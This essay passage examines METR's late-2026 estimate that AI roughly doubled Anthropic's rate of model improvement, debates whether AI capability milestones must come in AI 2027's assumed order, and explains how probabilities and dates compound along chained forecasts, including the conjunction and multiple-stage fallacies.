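In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR assessed whether Anthropic's AI was improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the acceleration was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

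Few outsiders have seen as much of an AI company's data as METR saw of Anthropic's. METR's list of sources, which Zvi quotes, includes unreleased models' test scores, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, the amount of code written, and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

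Anthropic had reported a lower figure, 1.7, when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to METR including newer models that were still unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these, which finished training between July and October. Anyone extrapolating from public models alone would therefore have been using outdated data.

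METR's overall judgment was less precise than the confidence interval. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Different methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, although Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that almost all were near 2.

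The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Rodriguez explains that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, in which case part of its acceleration would not apply to the whole field. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may have been less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that training compute had not been growing faster than before. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration in late 2025, but METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI still helped mainly as an assistant and did little work fully autonomously.

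If 80% of the gain comes from AI, a pace of 1.9 implies that AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). This matches the figure Lifland and colleagues took from the assessment. They calculate that an AI-driven speed-up of this size puts reality five months ahead of AI 2027. This is consistent with their August grade of 70% to 90%, because the grade covers several measures of progress, while the new comparison covers only AI's contribution to research speed. AI could be speeding up research sooner than in the scenario while its test scores are still behind.

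The evidence for the 80% is hard to judge. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because staff had put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers speed up. METR acknowledged that this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team disagreed somewhat, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

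METR said it might be overstating the acceleration, because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But the figure could soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident.

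### Is the twofold figure right?

The philosopher Toby Ord interpreted the test scores differently. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

If Ord is right and METR's 80% still applies, AI's contribution is a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. That would be much less surprising, because Zvi reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times in 2026.

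Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. Rodriguez adds that the redacted evidence made METR take the twofold figure more seriously. This answer is reasonable for people who trust METR, but others cannot check it because the evidence is redacted.

Outsiders can check part of the case with public data. The economist Karthik Tadepalli did so expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced. Two other economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding makes the 80% figure look less secure, though it may be compatible with METR's result, since spending pays for experiments, data and staff as well as training compute.

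Greenblatt accepted that he had been seriously wrong. He now considers the assessment strong evidence for superintelligence within one or two years. Zvi was surprised that so many people were surprised, because Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Opus 5.5 in September.

### Progress on companies' own work

The energy and technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the forecasts have failed on a more important measure. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often AI succeeds at tasks of different lengths inside their own companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these figures to calculate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible.

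Estimates based on METR's tasks and the Epoch index are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one. The task lengths in AI 2027 are more than 100 times longer. Forecasters had expected a gap of only up to about tenfold, because METR does not time people who already know the code.

A fixed gap would only delay the forecasts. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling the companies' own work would be about 20 months behind the benchmark. But Naam finds the gap is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark or AI 2027 would imply.

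Naam's data come from real work, which makes them more relevant to an automated coder than most benchmarks are. But researchers choose which tasks to give to AI and may hand over harder ones as it improves, so the success rate could stay flat while ability rises. The figures also cover different companies from METR's assessment, and Anthropic has not published anything as detailed. So METR and Naam could both be right. AI might greatly speed up a company's research by doing many short tasks while still failing at most long ones. That would weaken forecasts that use the time horizon to predict when the automated coder will arrive, but it would not rule out an early take-off.

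### What Anthropic has disclosed since

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI helps the company make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in August that its acceleration was below this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the company's private figures. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

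On 10 November, the same day as the AI Futures update, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on its observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

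Anthropic also admitted that it had noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. If a company with all the data can miss such a change, outsiders may not be able to tell when a milestone arrived until long afterwards.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report with the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

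On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to soon. He also announced that Anthropic would start training its next base model at least six weeks late, in January instead of November, to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can verify the delay. The delay also makes the latest forecast harder to score, because that forecast applies only if there is no "substantial" deliberate slowdown. Six weeks at one company probably doesn't qualify, but the forecasters have not made clear what would.

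### What the revisions can show

Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, but they shouldn't be able to predict which way. Someone who gives an event a 40% chance and expects to say 50% next month should say 50% now. For a good forecaster, therefore:

**present probability = average of the possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is**

If a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving in any year, given that it has not arrived already, it has about a 49% chance of arriving within three years. After one year, that probability rises to 100% if the milestone has arrived and falls to 36% if it has not, because only two years remain. The weighted average is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 36%, or about 49%, so the expected revision is zero.

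A median date does not follow this rule. In the same example, the median is always about three years away, so it moves a year later with each year that passes without the milestone. There is an 80% chance of this in any given year. A forecaster can therefore keep postponing a median without making a mistake, which headlines about slipping AI dates often leave out. But the passage of time does not fully explain the December 2025 revision, which moved the medians for the coder one to two years later after only eight months.

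Repeated revisions in one direction are still a warning sign of bias, especially when they go against this natural drift. The coder medians moved later once and then earlier twice, and the November forecast implies a third move earlier. If each direction were equally likely, three consecutive moves would all go the same way a quarter of the time, so the run alone is weak evidence of bias. Kokotajlo's median for AGI has also moved both ways, later until January 2026 and earlier since.

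A shift in the median can also overstate how much a forecaster's view has changed. Lifland's median for the automated coder moved two and a half years earlier between December 2025 and August 2026, but the probability he gave to its arrival by mid-2027 stayed at about 10%. Someone planning for the earliest plausible arrival would have had almost no reason to change their plan.

The November revision was different because it affected the near future. Suppose a forecaster raised the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 from 20% to 55%. That would require evidence about five times as likely if the researcher is coming in 2027 as it would be otherwise. METR's assessment may be that strong if AI has raised the pace of progress by a factor of 1.7, but it is much weaker evidence if the true factor is 1.3.

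The AI Futures team also had to interpret a result that its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. An error in the model was a more natural explanation than luck. For example, if there was initially a 20% chance that the model badly underestimated AI's contribution, and a corrected model would have given the result a 30% chance, then seeing the result raises the probability of that error to about 65%. Lifland and colleagues concluded that their model had been wrong and listed several possible reasons without settling on one.

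METR's assessment suggests that the December 2025 revision lowered the estimate of AI's early speed-up too much, and that the higher speed-up in AI 2027 may have been closer to the truth. But if the original dates turn out to be about right, that will be partly because of a bug that exaggerated the early speed-up.

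## Do the milestones have to come in the assumed order?

In AI 2027, AI takes over coding first, then AI research, then every other kind of mental work. Part of that order follows from how Kokotajlo and Lifland defined the milestones. The rest depends on which abilities are easiest to train and on what AI companies choose to automate, so it could turn out differently.

### Why coding might come first

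Code is unusually easy to check because a computer can run a program's tests thousands of times without anyone watching. Redwood Research points out that this helps AI both during training, when the company can automatically reward code that works, and later, when the AI can write its own tests for a project and keep changing the program until it passes them. Mistakes do little harm because the tests usually expose them.

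Research ideas are harder to check, since finding out whether one is good may take an expensive experiment and some skill in interpreting it. The Redwood Research post describes a test in early 2026 that used the same set-up for software engineering and AI research. On two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years of labour, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task, it made between a few days and a little over a week of progress. It spent most of its time on small adjustments and was poor at finding ideas or deciding which to pursue. The comparison is a little unfair, because the research task was to improve something that people had already optimized heavily.

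AI companies also have a strong reason to automate their own research before other work, such as accounting, because an AI that helps with AI research makes the company's next AI better. A survey for OpenAI's *Research acceleration* asked researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. The median answer to a separate question about headcount was 40%.

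Finally, some abilities depend on others. An AI can't run its own experiments unless it can write the code for them. It may also need to see the results of many experiments before it gets good at choosing them, and a good coder can run small ones with few resources.

### Definitions, technical needs and expectations

These arguments support different parts of the order, and some parts are much more secure than others.

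| Claim about the order | Why it might hold | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The superhuman coder comes no later than the superhuman AI researcher | By definition: in AI 2027, a researcher's job includes coding | Nothing, though both could arrive together |
| The superintelligent AI researcher comes no later than artificial superintelligence | By definition: AI research is a cognitive task | Nothing, though both could arrive together |
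| AI codes well before it chooses experiments well | Technical: code is easier to check | A better way to train judgment |
| AI automates AI research before most other office work | Expectation: companies will put their own work first | Other jobs prove easier to automate |
| Artificial superintelligence follows soon after the superhuman AI researcher | Expectation: AI research speeds itself up enough | Too few chips, too little data, or a deliberate halt |

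The AI Futures Project's newer definitions loosen even the first row. The test for the superhuman AI researcher now covers research as a whole, so an AI could in principle make up for weak coding by choosing experiments very well. It might then pass while the company still valued its human programmers more than its AI ones. The definition no longer rules this out, though it is unlikely given what AI is good at today.

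Later milestones may have no natural order. Redwood Research forecasts when AI will outdo top experts at any remote work, and when it will contribute more than people do to fighting wars and to the whole industrial chain behind AI, from mines to chip factories. Either could happen first. The author's median for the industrial and military milestone is late 2034, and his median for the remote-work one works out to around the second half of the same year.

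### Uneven progress

A milestone such as the automated coder treats coding as one ability, but AI is much further ahead on some coding tasks than on others. In March 2026, Redwood Research estimated that the time horizon was about 20 times METR's figure on easily checked software tasks but between a third and a half of METR's figure on companies' ordinary work, which is a gap of 40 to 60 times.

If the horizon doubles every four months, AI would reach any given horizon on the easily checked tasks 21 to 24 months before it does on ordinary work. AI 2027 allows only nine months between superhuman coder and artificial superintelligence. If progress on coding is spread over two years, AI could begin the later steps well before it finishes the first.

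The 20-fold figure is one researcher's estimate, based on his own trials and other people's demonstrations, and he thought a gap well above 100-fold was plausible. It applies only to tasks that need no new ideas, and only at a 50% success rate. He believed the horizon for 90% success was far shorter.

He thinks the gap exists because AI does best when it can see its own mistakes. In his view, its ability drops sharply from tasks it can check itself to tasks only its trainers can check. The further drop to tasks that are hard for anyone to check seems much smaller. He also thinks AI's judgment in unclear cases is improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to do long tasks.

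Little of AI research is easy to check in this sense. The clearest examples are writing a fast implementation of an exactly specified experiment, building internal tools, and testing prompts against a cheap benchmark. An AI that was extremely good at these tasks would probably speed up research moderately until something else limited it. But much current progress comes from fairly routine research, so AI systems that engineer very quickly but have mediocre judgment could still speed it up a lot. AI might therefore transform research before it becomes a superhuman AI researcher.

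OpenAI found similar unevenness in its own research. Its agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The lowest rate was for a coding task, which doesn't fit a simple picture where coding comes first and the rest of research later. But the coding tasks may have been harder examples of their kind, so the success rates don't rank abilities exactly.

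### Swapped, merged and missing milestones

On one benchmark, AI has already reached the milestones in a different order, matching professionals before any company had an automated coder. The benchmark, OpenAI's GDPval, consists of realistic tasks from many occupations. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. Epoch AI doesn't conclude from this that AI equals professionals across much of the economy, because AI's economic effects have remained small, which suggests that the benchmark leaves out much of what the jobs involve.

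AI may pass tests in one order and take over work in another. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, raise the same concern about AI research and propose tracking automation more directly. One of their measures is capital's share of research spending, which should rise if companies replace researchers with chips.

Two milestones could also merge. Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for this with the coder and the researcher. Sudden improvement is possible because an AI that reliably notices and repairs its own errors can work on tasks of almost any length. Redwood Research thinks this has already made the time horizon on easily checked tasks grow faster than exponentially. If research judgment improved as abruptly, the coder and the researcher might arrive so close together that outsiders would see them as one event.

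AI might even bypass human-like research judgment. The Redwood Research author imagines an extreme case in which AI completes easily checked tasks a trillion times faster and more cheaply than people but is otherwise no better than today's AI. He expects research would still accelerate enormously, perhaps through vast numbers of small experiments. Such an AI would be doing a different job from the best human researchers, so nobody could say when it had matched them.

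Other milestones may have no clear date. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by Ajeya Cotra, describes a dispute over whether Claude Opus 4.5 was already AGI. The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that it basically was, or at least met OpenAI's definition, while Cotra and others disagreed. Henry Papadatos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI, gives a reason for such disputes in eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026). He says AI systems are already quite general, "but in messy, incomplete ways".

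A milestone could also arrive without the next one following. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Tom Davidson moved strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). A shortage of chips had not prevented AI labour from roughly doubling the pace of progress, which in his view rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. But chips could still become a bottleneck later, and new algorithms might depend on ever larger training runs. In that case, a company could have a superhuman AI researcher for years without reaching superintelligence.

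Some people doubt that AI will ever reach milestones beyond those in AI 2027. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss AI that could maintain itself and keep growing if every human died. Cotra thinks such AI is fairly near, while Lee thinks it might never happen.

### The order in 2026

By autumn 2026, Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and METR attributed most of the gain to AI. But in a post quoted by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish summarized METR as concluding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

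AI 2027's forecasters always assumed that AI would help with research before it could do all the coding, so a large speed-up before full automation doesn't by itself reverse the order. They expected software to improve five times as fast once AI reached the first milestone, a superhuman coder. The AI-driven part of METR's estimate for 2026 is an overall speed-up of 1.7. If half of AI progress comes from software and AI speeds up only that half, software is improving 2.4 times as fast. Anthropic would then still be below the first milestone, though with more acceleration than the forecasters expected at that stage.

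The evidence makes it hard to tell how far AI has progressed through the sequence. AI 2027 ties each research speed-up to a milestone, but in 2026 AI's contribution to research speed was ahead of the scenario's timetable while the broader set of measures was behind it.

The forecasters' own model also suggests that research judgment has been improving alongside coding. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched METR's figure, AI's research taste in September 2026 typically equalled that of a median human researcher. They inferred this from the speed-up rather than measuring it. Redwood Research had earlier judged that, at the rate of progress in March, AI was at least several years from matching the research taste of top experts. The two claims concern different levels of skill, so both could be true. But if the simulations are right, AI began progressing towards the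 researcher milestone well before completing the coder milestone.

A counterexample to the assumed order would be a company where AI originated the most important research ideas while people still had to write the code. METR found something closer to the reverse, with people directing the research and AI assisting. This evidence is consistent with the broad order from coding to research, but not with sharp boundaries between the milestones. Later tests of the order may be less clear. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

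### Many services instead of one researcher

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his ideas about nanotechnology, argued in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI could consist of many services, each built for a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Some services would develop new ones, so AI research would be automated piece by piece. AI could eventually do nearly everything without any single system resembling a superhuman researcher.

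Drexler's picture makes the milestones less dramatic but doesn't eliminate them. The AI Futures Project's tests depend on whether a company could rely on AI for its coding or research, and a collection of services could pass them as easily as one system could. His picture is a stronger challenge to the idea of a sudden arrival, since the date would depend on the last few services that still needed people.

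Developments since 2019 give some support to both sides. Companies have built general models that can write code, translate and analyse data, rather than a separate system for each task, which supports the forecasters. But OpenAI's success rates range from 25% to 79% within one field, which looks much like automation happening piece by piece.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered another alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate the invention of new AI methods from the building of useful products, the adoption of those products, and the slower changes to organizations and laws needed to benefit from them. Each stage has its own pace, so a laboratory breakthrough could come years or decades before any transformation of society, as happened with electricity.

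Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher, similarly argues in eWeek that nobody can simply put a superintelligent computer into military or government structures that have evolved over decades. The gap between AI's GDPval scores and its small economic effects also fits this view.

Kokotajlo and Lifland can accept most of this, because their milestones happen inside one AI company. Such a company can start using its own new model the day training ends. Anthropic's acceleration shows that AI can change research inside a company while the wider economy changes much less. The objection is much stronger against anyone who treats the arrival of superintelligence as the date of transformative AI.

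Narayanan also argues that the outside world limits how fast AI itself can improve. In Cotra and Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra explains Narayanan's reasoning using the examples of self-driving cars and agents that book travel. Developers have to test these systems in real conditions so that the systems can learn from their failures. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects.

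A company can avoid much of this delay when it automates its own research, because the failures happen on its own computers. The delay would be harder to avoid with artificial superintelligence, which must also excel at negotiation, medicine and management. If AI can't learn these skills from simulations and existing records, it may have to wait for real experience, and the last step of AI 2027 would then take much longer than the earlier ones.

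### Assumptions about technological change

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that such disputes are not mainly about AI's technical details. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics". In their account, the two camps disagree about whether machines can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether innovation will keep overcoming the obstacles to it. Fisher and Severini think science cannot settle any of these questions.

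The question about obstacles is the most relevant to a sequence of milestones. Progress stagnates if obstacles multiply faster than innovations, and stays steady if the two keep pace. If innovations multiply faster, each makes the next easier and progress accelerates. The later steps of AI 2027 depend on progress accelerating. As a reason for caution, Fisher and Severini cite a finding that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years.

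A long argument between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis illustrates the problem. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off but believes that one that improves faster replaces it, so overall progress stays exponential. Modis thinks that the whole process will level off too. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long that will take.

Past predictions give little support to either side. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted that progress would become almost vertical by 2025. In 2005 Modis fitted a levelling curve to internet adoption and expected it to stop at around 72% of the population. Adoption in the United States has since reached about 92%.

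AI 2027 can reasonably be defended against part of this criticism, because it gives probabilities for the next few years and doesn't need a law that holds for all of history. Fisher and Severini themselves distinguish "weak" transformationalists, who make forecasts of this kind, from "strong" ones, who consider the outcome inevitable. Forecasters can also measure some of what the two camps disagree about, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they tested whether acceleration could already sustain itself.

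But such measurements cover only a year or two, and a curve that is about to level off can look just like one that isn't. Forecasters have to assume what happens next, which may be why, as Sarma and colleagues report, people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines, even when they use the same definitions.

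## How does uncertainty build up along a chain of steps?

A fixed-sequence forecast comes true only if several things happen one after another. Each may be likely even when the whole sequence is unlikely. People tend to overestimate the forecast's probability when they read it as a story, and can easily underestimate it when they break it into many stages.

### Multiplying probabilities

Suppose an outcome requires four steps, each with an 80% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all four succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

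Steps in AI development usually do affect one another. A company that has built an automated coder has shown that its methods work, and it has a new tool for the next step. Suppose that success at the first step raises the chance of each later one to 95%. The whole chain then has a 69% chance (0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). The general rule is:

**chance of A, B and C = chance of A × chance of B if A happens × chance of C if A and B happen**

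Each step's probability has to be its chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. In the example, a later step can have an 80% chance overall if its chance is 20% when the first step fails. Multiplying these overall figures gives 41%, but the right answer is 69%. With only the overall figures, the chain's chance of success could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. It is 80% if the four steps always succeed or fail together, and 20% if no two ever fail together.

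### Adding uncertain dates

When a forecast gives dates, the uncertain quantities are the date of the first milestone and the gaps after it. Suppose the first date has a standard deviation (a measure of typical error) of one year, the next two gaps half a year each, and the last gap one year. If the errors are independent, a delay at one step is often offset by an early arrival at another, and the standard deviation of the final date is:

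**√(1² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.6 years**

If the errors all move together, they don't offset each other, and the standard deviations add up to 3 years. For bell-shaped errors, an 80% interval for the final date would be about four years wide if the errors are independent and almost eight years wide if they move together.

In the AI Futures Project's model, take-off tends to be fast when the coder arrives early, so the errors are positively correlated. Kokotajlo suggests that a late coder might bring an extremely fast take-off, which would make the correlation negative. With a correlation of −0.5 between the first date and the total of the later gaps, the standard deviation would fall to about 1.1 years.

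Typical dates are harder to add than typical errors because step lengths, like milestone dates, have long-tailed distributions. Suppose a step has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. Its median length is one year. Two such independent steps have only a 36% chance of both taking one year, so their median total is six years, not two.

The same thing happens with smoother distributions. Take four independent gaps, each with a median of one year and a constant chance of ending at any moment. Their total has a median of 5.3 years, and there is only a 30% chance that all four end within four years. If the gaps were always short together or long together, the median total would be four years. Linked gaps can therefore make the median date earlier and the final date more uncertain.

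Forecasters avoid the problem by running simulations. They draw a length for every gap, add up the lengths, repeat this thousands of times and take the median of the totals. In the AI 2027 take-off forecast, the gaps calculated from median inputs added up to about ten months, but the simulation's median for the whole take-off was thirteen months.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, but it often makes the story seem more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been deeply concerned with discrimination and social justice. The students chose whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist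 movement. Most of them (85%) chose the second option, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

Training reduced the error but did not remove it. When 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated the two statements on a scale, 36% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely.

Professional forecasters made the same mistake about world events. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

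In Linda's case, people may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that this can't explain the Istanbul result. Each forecaster saw only one statement, so nobody had a reason to read "suspension" as "suspension but no invasion".

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that a story supplies a cause. People find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to occur, and the first probability, which is higher, influences their answer. In another experiment, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question paired one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, the error rate fell to 29%.

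Each milestone in AI 2027 causes the next, which is the kind of structure that produces this error. Readers may find the story convincing for that reason alone. But the experiments used statements of a sentence or two, so they don't show how strongly a long scenario sways people. The AI 2027 team also estimated their dates with separate models, so the fallacy is more likely to mislead readers than to distort the dates.

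Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but "highly misleading" as the main tool for judging probability. They warned that scenarios make an outcome reached through a series of likely steps seem more likely than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. A stalled take-off is the second kind of outcome, because it could result from a chip shortage, a war, a new law or an unforeseen technical obstacle, all of which make less compelling stories than success.

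### The multiple-stage fallacy

Breaking an event into stages can also make it seem less likely than it is. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which put his overall chance at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably much stronger than he first appeared, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. With chances of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% at the six stages, Trump's overall chance would have been 14%.

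Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. The blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes him as saying that forecasters multiply probabilities that don't assume the earlier stages succeeded, overlook other routes to the same outcome, and prefer middling probabilities to very high ones. Yudkowsky added that even forecasters who know to assume earlier success tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one would.

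The preference for middling numbers greatly distorts the estimate for a long chain. If ten steps each have a 95% chance, given the earlier ones, the whole chain has a 60% chance. A cautious forecaster who gives each step 80% gets 11%. Overlooking a route also makes the estimate too low. If a chain has a 41% chance and a separate, independent route has a 30% chance, the outcome has a 59% chance.

The post's author had a personal interest in the question because Yudkowsky had used the author's estimate of whether cryonics would work as an "egregious" example. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. The author replied that the estimate did use conditional probabilities and that no other route was likely enough to matter. The author accepted that an early version was wrong to give a 75% chance of failure for unlisted "other" reasons, and corrected it.

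The author also defended the method in general. Businesses predict what share of potential customers will buy by estimating the share that passes each stage, and this works better than guessing the final share directly. But businesses can measure each stage from past customers, whereas there are no past cases of building AGI to measure.

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that multiplying stages gives answers that are systematically too low. The multiplication is sound, so any bias must come from the probabilities people assign or the stages they choose. The method can also give answers that are too high. Someone who lists ten independent routes to an outcome and gives each a 10% chance will conclude that the outcome is 65% likely.

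### Ten steps to below 1%

The most thorough chained forecast of this kind is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics and a strong record in forecasting competitions. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%.

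To meet the forecast's very high bar, AI must be doing nearly all valuable work by 2043, including physical work, on a large scale and for no more than $25 an hour.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones succeed | Chance by 2043 | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | Nobody yet knew how |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | People learn many skills through years of practice |
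| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | Costs might have to fall about 100,000-fold |
| Cheap, capable robots are available | 60% | The world might need 40 million new ones a year |
| Industry makes enough chips and power | 46% | A new chip factory takes three to five years to build |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | Governments may fear unemployment and loss of security |
| AI doesn't cause a delay itself | 90% | Advanced AI might advise people to slow down |
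| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | An invasion of Taiwan could stop most AI chip production |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | Engineered viruses may become easier to make |
| A depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | Investment could collapse |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | |

The cost step lowers the overall probability most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure. Running an equivalent AI on 2023 chips would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. They allowed for AI needing far more or far less computation than a brain, combined this with a forecast of chip prices, and estimated a 16% chance that the cost would fall below $25 an hour.

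That figure is sensitive to the exact limit. Several combinations in their calculation come to almost exactly $25 an hour, and they counted these as failures. Counting them as successes would raise the step's probability to about 25% and the total to about 0.6%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked whether their own framework was a trick. They answered that their steps were general enough to cover many routes, since none of them assumed a particular algorithm. They also tried to make every probability conditional. For example, they raised their estimate of the risk of war because a country might attack a rival that was close to AGI.

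Their best defence is that the same framework gives a 41% chance for 2100, so it doesn't automatically produce a tiny number. The learning step disappears because there would be time to train AI at human speed, and the chance of meeting the cost limit rises to 75%. The deadline therefore accounts for much of the pessimism, but the estimates for 2043 could still be wrong.

Some of the steps are debatable. The contest's definition requires robots, for example, but AI could transform society without doing nearly all physical work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers who disagreed about robots to set that step to 100%, which raises the overall probability to 0.7%.

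The probability for the chip and power step may also not be fully conditional on the earlier steps. Most of the 16% for the cost step comes from cases where AI needs only a tiny fraction of the brain's computation, and such AI would also need fewer chips. At the low end of their range, doing a tenth of the world's work would take about 300,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut chips) and 30 large power plants. Their figures imply roughly an 80% chance of supplying that much. They used 46%, partly because training might need far more. With 80% for this step and 100% for robots, the total is about 1.2%, which is above the limit in their title but far below the judges' range.

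### What events have tested

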